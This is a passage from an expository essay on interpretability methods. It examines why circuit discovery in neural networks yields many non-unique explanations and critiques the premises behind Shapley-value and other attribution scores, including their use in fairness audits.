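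The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no reliable sign of different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialisation. They found a similar pattern in a smaller test on subject–verb agreement.

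An insensitive test could also produce this negative result, so they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same procedure found differences in both structure and function. The word-frequency result still covers only connections between whole components. It doesn't rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component, which is where the IOI examples in Gemma 2 2B differed.

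The experiment also exposed a problem with how researchers test faithfulness. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected, so a circuit can seem faithful because of connections that aren't part of it. In the experiment, this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

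Even repeated searches within one frequency band returned different circuits, so some of the variation came from the sampled examples and the search. The circuits found also depend on the search method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, while circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task shared only 23%.

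### Counting every circuit in a small network

Searches that find different circuits might simply be wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a unique circuit exists by using networks small enough to check every candidate. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the field's tests.

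Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test inputs.

They then looked for ways to interpret each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. A neuron can have more than one consistent reading. For example, a neuron that outputs a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Counting 1 and 2 as "on" makes it an OR gate, while counting only 2 makes it an AND gate. An interpretation is valid if the readings of all the neurons are consistent with each other from input to output. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

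Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They counted a match only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

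The totals overstate how many different explanations there are. A perfect circuit does not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only in connections that do nothing. Five such connections, each of which could be included or left out, would turn one circuit into 32. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if both parts do the same job, both explanations are true, and it would be false only to say that one part does it alone. The two algorithms for XOR are a more serious conflict, because they differ in what the network computes before it reaches its answer.

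A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, examined when equivalent circuits arise in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers again produced significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor, as networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. This suggests that a single circuit may be least informative for narrow tasks, which researchers choose because they are easy to study.

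Results from such small networks may not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The argument relies on the large number of possible circuits. Suppose for illustration that 40 connections each add between 0 and 1 to the logit difference. They form about 10¹² subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 40. If this range is divided into steps of 0.001, at least one step must contain the totals of more than 27 million subsets. Differences this small do not change the prediction when the right answer leads by a clear margin.

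Circuits that match in this way agree in their totals, but their parts need not do the same job. Such circuits can exist even when the network's behaviour is perfectly additive, so non-uniqueness can come from a weak test of faithfulness as well as from redundancy. For example, if three heads add 1, 2 and 3 to the logit difference and any positive total gives the right answer, each head alone passes a test that checks only the prediction, but none passes a test that requires the full difference of 6.

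### Responses to non-uniqueness

One response is to report every circuit that passes. This is the most transparent option, but a list of 910,000 interpretations is no easier to understand than the network. For language models, nobody can produce the full list, and even a sample takes a lot of computation. Finding Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

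One suggestion is to summarise repeated searches by keeping only the connections that appear in most of them. This removes noise, but it can also remove connections the circuit needs. Suppose any one of three connections is enough, and each search keeps one at random. Over many searches, each connection appears in about a third of the circuits, so the majority rule would drop all three, leaving a circuit that does not work. A better summary would record that the circuit needs at least one of the three, which requires identifying such sets of alternatives, known as OR gates.

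Another response is to demand more agreement under interventions. For the two interchangeable heads, the completeness test rejects the circuits with only one head and accepts the circuit with both. In principle, this solves the problem of which components to list. Suppose that C passes the test exactly for every set K, including sets with components outside C. Choosing K as everything outside a set S gives

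v(S) = v(S ∩ C)

where S ∩ C contains the components that S and C have in common. If C₁ and C₂ both pass, then v(S) = v(S ∩ C₁) = v(S ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂), so their common part passes too. There is therefore exactly one smallest circuit that passes. It contains every component that affects the output in at least one context, which means all the components that are not dummies in the sense of the Shapley axioms.

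This unique circuit could be nearly the whole network, because almost every component of a language model probably has a small effect in some context. Confirming it would also take an exponential number of tests. Allowing small errors makes the circuit smaller but makes the choice of circuit arbitrary again. If two heads add 0.06 each and the tolerance is 0.1, a circuit can omit either head but not both. The test also doesn't establish what the components compute. Méloux and colleagues recommend using stricter requirements from the theory of causal abstraction. Under these, an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify anything it leaves out.

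Choosing the simplest circuit takes less work but often leaves more than one candidate. A and B are equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their networks either. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

The last response is to accept several explanations and judge each by its purpose. However, a circuit validated for one purpose may fail at another, since removing the parts that are enough to reproduce a behaviour may not disable it. Méloux and colleagues compare the coexistence of several explanations with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. This comparison overstates how equivalent circuits are, because the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B make different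 predictions about what happens when A is ablated. An experiment can therefore show that each is missing something.

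## Whether an attribution can be fair

When either of two heads is enough to produce an output, a minimal circuit includes one of them arbitrarily. The Shapley value avoids this choice by giving each head ½. Many people would call that fair, and Wang, Wiens and Lundberg describe the ideas behind such scores as game-theoretic fairness principles. The case for using the word rests on four premises:

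1. The players are given. A network has a definite list of parts that share the credit.
2. Every subset of these parts has a well-defined value v(S).
3. The Shapley axioms (efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity) state what fairness requires.
4. One number per part is what an explanation needs.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows from the uniqueness theorem, because only one division satisfies the axioms. Nobody disputes the theorem, so the objections are to the premises. Most published objections are about scores for input features, and some of them are weaker when the players are components inside a network.

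### What counts as a player

Suppose that either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce an output of 1, so each gets ½ of the credit. An analyst then counts A as two parts, A₁ and A₂, both of which A needs to work. The three parts can switch on in six orders. A produces the output only if A₁ and A₂ both come before B, which happens in two of the six, so A's total credit falls to ⅓ although the network is unchanged.

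| How the analyst counts A | A's total | B |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two parts, both needed | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ten parts, all needed | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| Two parts, either one enough | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The last row describes a head with a different internal structure. In that case, splitting the head raises its total.

A transformer's heads and MLP blocks give researchers a common convention for dividing up the network, but they don't settle which parts should receive credit. The designers fixed the number of heads before training, and a trained head does not necessarily do exactly one job.

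Another reply is to divide the credit in stages, first among the heads and then within each head. A then keeps its ½ however finely the analyst splits it. But the scores can then depend on the order in which a network does its computation, even when the result is the same. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows this with Deep SHAP, a method that applies the Shapley value layer by layer, and the product x₁·x₂·x₃, with all three inputs going from 0 to 1. The inputs' scores are ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃). Dividing the credit in a single stage gives each input ⅓ in both cases.

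Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a defect because they want scores to depend only on the function a network computes. It is less clearly a defect in component attribution, where the order of the steps is part of what the researcher wants to explain. The researcher still has to justify the grouping, and heads can be grouped by layer, by role or in many other ways.

Path contributions are a better reply because a head's contribution always equals the sum of the contributions of the paths through it. If A's activation is A₁·A₂, and A₁, A₂ and B all rise together from 0 to 1, A gets ⅓ whether the analyst reports the head or its parts. However, A gets less than B only because its activation rises later along the straight line. Shapley Flow also solves part of the problem, though counting one edge out of the input as two can still change the shares.

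### The value of a subset

In the earlier health example, one person's score for age changed sign depending on how the method handled absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that such choices make the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. One common choice, the conditional method, averages the model's output over the training examples that match the features still present.

The conditional method can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. In one example, a model outputs y² and never uses x. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. Knowing that x is 5 identifies this case just as well as knowing that y is 5, so each feature gets half of the difference between 25 and the average output of 2.5. The method also gave credit to unused features in a linear model of diabetes, which didn't use seven of its ten features.

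The conditional method gives all features equal scores when every feature value in an example is unique in the data, because any single feature then identifies the example. This would make the method useless for attention heads. A head's exact output rarely repeats across prompts, so one intact head would identify the prompt, and each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would get 1/144 of the total. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest counting nearby values as matches, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count.

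Ablation and patching avoid this problem by changing components independently, but the resulting combinations may never have occurred in training. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the other two. Changing only the third input produces such a combination, and the model's response to it affects the scores.

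Components have the same problem. Suppose that on every real prompt, heads A and B are either both 0 or both 1. Four different networks would then behave identically on real prompts and still get different scores:

| Output | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A·B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 11A − 10B | 11 | −10 |

The best reply is that component attribution should be sensitive to these differences. In the first network, the output depends on A and not on B, so a researcher who wants to know how the network works should credit A alone. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg call this being true to the model instead of true to the data. The reply works when an artificial state reveals the ordinary mechanism, but less well when the state sets off reactions that are normally rare, such as a large change in the normalisation step, because part of v(S) is then the network's response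 to damage.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes a related objection. Shapley's original setting lets any group of players form a coalition, but the paper argues that explanations should leave out some sets of features, and that including them is one reason Shapley values mislead. Ablation experiments can run any subset of components, so every v(S) exists, but it may not be relevant. A model with 140 of its 144 heads ablated may do nothing recognisable, yet the Shapley value gives subsets of four heads as much total weight as subsets of any other size. Leaving them out requires a rule that the axioms don't supply.

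Attributions also depend on the baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against using zero for every feature, since the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. With the population average as the baseline, a person of average height and weight gets a score of zero for both. Sundararajan and Najmi defend the choice of baseline as a way to specify the explanation's purpose. If a bank has refused someone a loan, a baseline that matches the applicant's age and other fixed characteristics attributes the refusal entirely to things the applicant can change. Similarly, a second prompt in a patching experiment can set the question of why the model answered "Mary" and not "John". This is a good defence where there is a natural comparison, but Sundararajan and Najmi concede that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than the others.

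Attributions can depend even on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose only two names are possible and two heads each add exactly 3 to the logit difference, regardless of the other. If the difference starts at 0, the probability of the right name goes from 0.50 to 0.95 with one head and 0.998 with both, so the heads look redundant. If it starts at −6, the probability goes from 0.002 to 0.05 with one head and 0.50 with both, so the same heads seem to depend on each other. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) reports that the signs of the scores and the most important feature can differ depending on whether the output is measured as a probability, log-odds or a final decision.

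A researcher can make every v(S) well defined by choosing the baseline, the output scale and the type of intervention. The resulting division of credit is unique only for those choices.

### Symmetry and causal order

For two interchangeable heads, only the symmetry axiom requires equal scores. Without it, the other axioms allow scores of p and 1 − p for any p between 0 and 1. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that symmetry is often the wrong requirement. If one feature completely determines another, they say, we might want to give the cause all the credit, even when its effect carries identical information.

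Their method still averages over orders of the players, but the user decides how much weight each order gets. Any choice of weights satisfies efficiency, dummy and additivity. Putting causes before their effects favours root causes, and the reverse order favours immediate ones. In a test on census data, they trained a network to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later features. Sex accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy, while always predicting the larger income class would have been about 76% accurate.

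This reasoning changes when the players are components. Suppose head A passes a signal to head B, which passes it on to the output. Frye and colleagues use a conditional table, in which knowing a cause also reveals its effects, so switching on A first gives A all the credit. In an ablation experiment, an intact A has no effect on the output while B is ablated, so switching on A first gives B all the credit. Because putting causes first produces opposite results in the two cases, the rule does not transfer to circuits unless the table also changes.

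The best defence of the symmetry axiom is that if we know only the table, and two players look the same in it, we have no reason to favour either. This is persuasive for a survey, where the causes are often uncertain. *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes asymmetric Shapley values, requires the user to supply the causal order. Someone studying a network already knows which components feed which, and applying the symmetry axiom means ignoring that knowledge. Dropping the axiom still leaves the scores undetermined, though. The layers of a transformer are in a known order, but the 12 heads within each layer run in parallel, so the analyst has to choose how to weight the possible orders of those heads.

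### What additivity means for a network

Additivity is easiest to justify when someone actually adds outputs together. If v is an average over 1,000 prompts, the axiom makes a head's score for the whole set equal to the average of its scores for the individual prompts. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attribution as a forced linearisation of the model, and argue that it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

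The uniqueness proof instead uses the axiom to split a table into simple ones. For the two interchangeable heads, the split is A + B − A·B. But the network may contain no component that computes A·B and subtracts it. The three terms are a way of writing the table, and under the axiom we must treat them as separate games. That is a reasonable convention, but it is hard to see why an attribution must follow it to be fair.

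If activations can take intermediate values, infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out. For the output (x₁ + x₂)³, with x₁ going from 0 to 5 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the total change is 216. The Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46, and integrated gradients into 180 and 36. The integrated gradients split matches the 5:1 ratio of the inputs, which follows from a further axiom called proportionality. The Shapley value satisfies a different axiom, demand monotonicity. Under this axiom, if increasing a feature never lowers the output, increasing it must not lower that feature's score either. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional split a bit more principled in this example, but they don't claim that it is always the right one.

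### Degrees of responsibility

Efficiency makes obvious sense when people share a bill, because the shares have to cover it. Nobody has to pay anything out to the parts of a network, so we can ask whether their scores need to sum to the output at all. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that does not have this property. Roughly, the degree of responsibility of a cause is

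1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. Something that isn't a cause gets zero.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been critical. So k is 5, and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The eleven responsibilities sum to 11/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is already critical and has a responsibility of 1.

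| Case | Shapley value | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two heads is enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Both heads are needed | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Eleven voters, 11–0 | 1/11 each | 1/6 each |
| Six winning voters, 6–5 | 1/6 each | 1 each |

Unlike the Shapley value, responsibility distinguishes the two pairs of heads, because responsibility scores can sum to more than 1.

Responsibility also differs from the Shapley value in how it treats dormant backups. In the example of Suzy and Billy's rocks, each has responsibility ½ if the model records only who threw. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's responsibility is 1 and Billy's is 0. Suzy's 1 depends on considering a case where she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw somehow misses. If we rule that case out as unreasonable, her responsibility returns to ½ and Billy's stays at 0. An experimenter can create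 the equivalent case in a network by ablating the name-movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues did. A perfect but dormant backup therefore gets no responsibility, but its Shapley value is ½ if it can fully replace the one component it backs up.

People seem to think about responsibility in a broadly similar way, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016). The law does not always divide responsibility into shares either. Chockler and Halpern note that if Suzy and Billy each threw a rock and both rocks broke a $100 bottle, the American doctrine of joint and several liability would let the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money.

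Responsibility is not a better score for every purpose. Like the Shapley value, it depends on how we count the parts. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls eight of the eleven votes and another controls three. Their responsibilities are 1 and ½, although eleven separate voters would have 1/6 each. The measure also gives 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might be a better name, and mention work on a definition based on the Shapley value that would distinguish these two cases. If shares must sum to the total under one reasonable measure but not under another, the meaning of fairness alone does not justify the efficiency axiom.

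### One number for each part

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case where correct scores leave out what a researcher would want to know. A network adds four numbers. One hidden neuron computes the sum of the first two, and another computes the sum of the last two. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), the neurons compute 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14. Integrated gradients gives both neurons a score of 7, as would the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

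The scores are right, since each neuron supplies half of the output, but the neurons compute different things. Changing the first input from 3 to 8 raises the first neuron to 12 and leaves the second at 7. Geiger and colleagues stress that this is a limit on what a single number can express, not a flaw in integrated gradients. In their alternative, a researcher proposes an algorithm, matches its intermediate steps to places in the network, and replaces the activations there with values from other inputs. If the output always changes as the algorithm predicts, the researcher learns what each place represents and how later steps use it.

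Scores can separate the two neurons in this example if each neuron's score is split by input, which gives 3 and 4 for the first neuron and 5 and 2 for the second. This supports the use of path contributions, but it gives up the premise that one number per part is enough. The split scores also describe the neurons on only one input to the network. A neuron that always outputs the first number plus 4 would get the same total as the first neuron here but behave differently on the next input.

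A single score is still useful for deciding what to examine first. A researcher with 144 attention heads and time to study only ten can use the score to rank them, even if it does not explain what any head does.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger limit. Their theorem concerns a user who sees the scores for one example x and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in one of its features. The user has two possible behaviours in mind, such as the output rising or falling as the feature increases, over a range of ±δ around its present value. All the other features stay fixed. The theorem assumes that

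- the method is complete, so that the scores sum to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline distribution;
- the method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone;
- the feature can take values beyond both ends of the range, and the baseline distribution gives some probability to values there;
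- the class of possible models includes every function that has either behaviour inside the range and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, are complete and linear. Ordinary ReLU networks can meet the last condition when the behaviours are piecewise linear.

The conclusion is about error rates. Let specificity be the user's chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then, for any rule that uses only the scores,

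specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets ½ and ½, which already reaches this limit.

An example with one feature shows the idea behind the proof. Let the feature's value be 1 and its baseline 0, so the score is f(1) − f(0), and suppose f(0) = 0.

| Slope from 0 to 0.5 | Slope above 0.5 | Score | Output near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Stays the same |
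| 3 | −1 | 1 | Falls |

All three functions go from 0 to 1, so they have the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both, because changing the function outside the local range can change the score without affecting the behaviour inside it. Raising a feature with a positive score therefore may not raise the output, and the output may still be sensitive to a feature with a score of zero.

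Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since worst cases can be unrepresentative. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score did not match the sign of the local slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict how outputs would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

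The scores can be correct despite the theorem. In the table above, a score of 1 is exactly the change from the baseline to the present value, but the theorem shows that we can infer little from this change about what happens near the present value. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the model has ten features and its output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

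#### From input features to components

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem only for input features, but it seems straightforward to extend it partially by treating the activations at one layer, including the residual stream, as inputs to the rest of the network. If the rest of the network could be any member of a rich enough class, the same argument applies to small changes in one activation. This matters for steering, where researchers scale a component up or down slightly to change a model's behaviour. The extension does not directly cover components in different layers, because an earlier component affects later ones and the theorem assumes that all other features stay fixed.

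Most component experiments test the effect of removing a component rather than changing it slightly. A similar conclusion holds for removal without the theorem, because two heads get Shapley values of ½ each whether they combine as an OR gate or an AND gate. A researcher therefore can't predict from those values what removing one head will do.

The theorem also assumes a user who has only the attribution scores. Most interpretability researchers can access the weights too, so they can patch a component and see how the output changes. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to rely on attribution alone, but a weak objection to using scores to choose which experiments to run.

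*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a different conflict, which is that no ranking of strongly correlated input features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the Rashomon property, the existence of equally good models that disagree. If one such model relies on the first of two correlated features and another relies on the second, a ranking that must put one feature first cannot be faithful to both models. Because the conflict is between models, it is a problem for someone who wants a ranking to survive retraining, but it does not prevent a faithful ranking for one fixed network.

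### Fairness to people

Fairness in dividing credit concerns how a fixed total is shared among parts, and a low score cannot wrong a head or a neuron. This is different from fairness to people, which concerns how a model treats those it affects. If a lender's model rejected applicants because of their race, the Shapley value would divide its output by the same axioms as it would for a model that treated everyone properly.

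Researchers use attribution to look for discrimination, so the problems with the premises have practical consequences. Kumar and colleagues describe two audits of what is effectively the same model. Suppose its output is the sum of two independent features, A and B, which each contribute 1, and B is the applicant's sex. Another feature, C, matches B exactly in the data. With a conditional table, B scores 1 if the auditor leaves C out, but B and C score ½ each if the auditor includes it. Including C therefore halves the apparent influence of sex without changing any applicant's result.

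A developer can also exploit the artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the unrealistic combinations that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional method can also make a model look unfair, by giving a large score to a protected feature that the model never uses.

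Asymmetric Shapley values come closer to testing fairness to people, because Frye and colleagues designed one application of them for that purpose. It tests for unresolved discrimination, which occurs when a sensitive attribute such as gender influences a decision other than through features considered legitimate. Someone first has to decide which features are legitimate. Whether a lender may consider employment gaps, which are more common among women, is a legal and moral question, and the answer determines which order of features the test should use.
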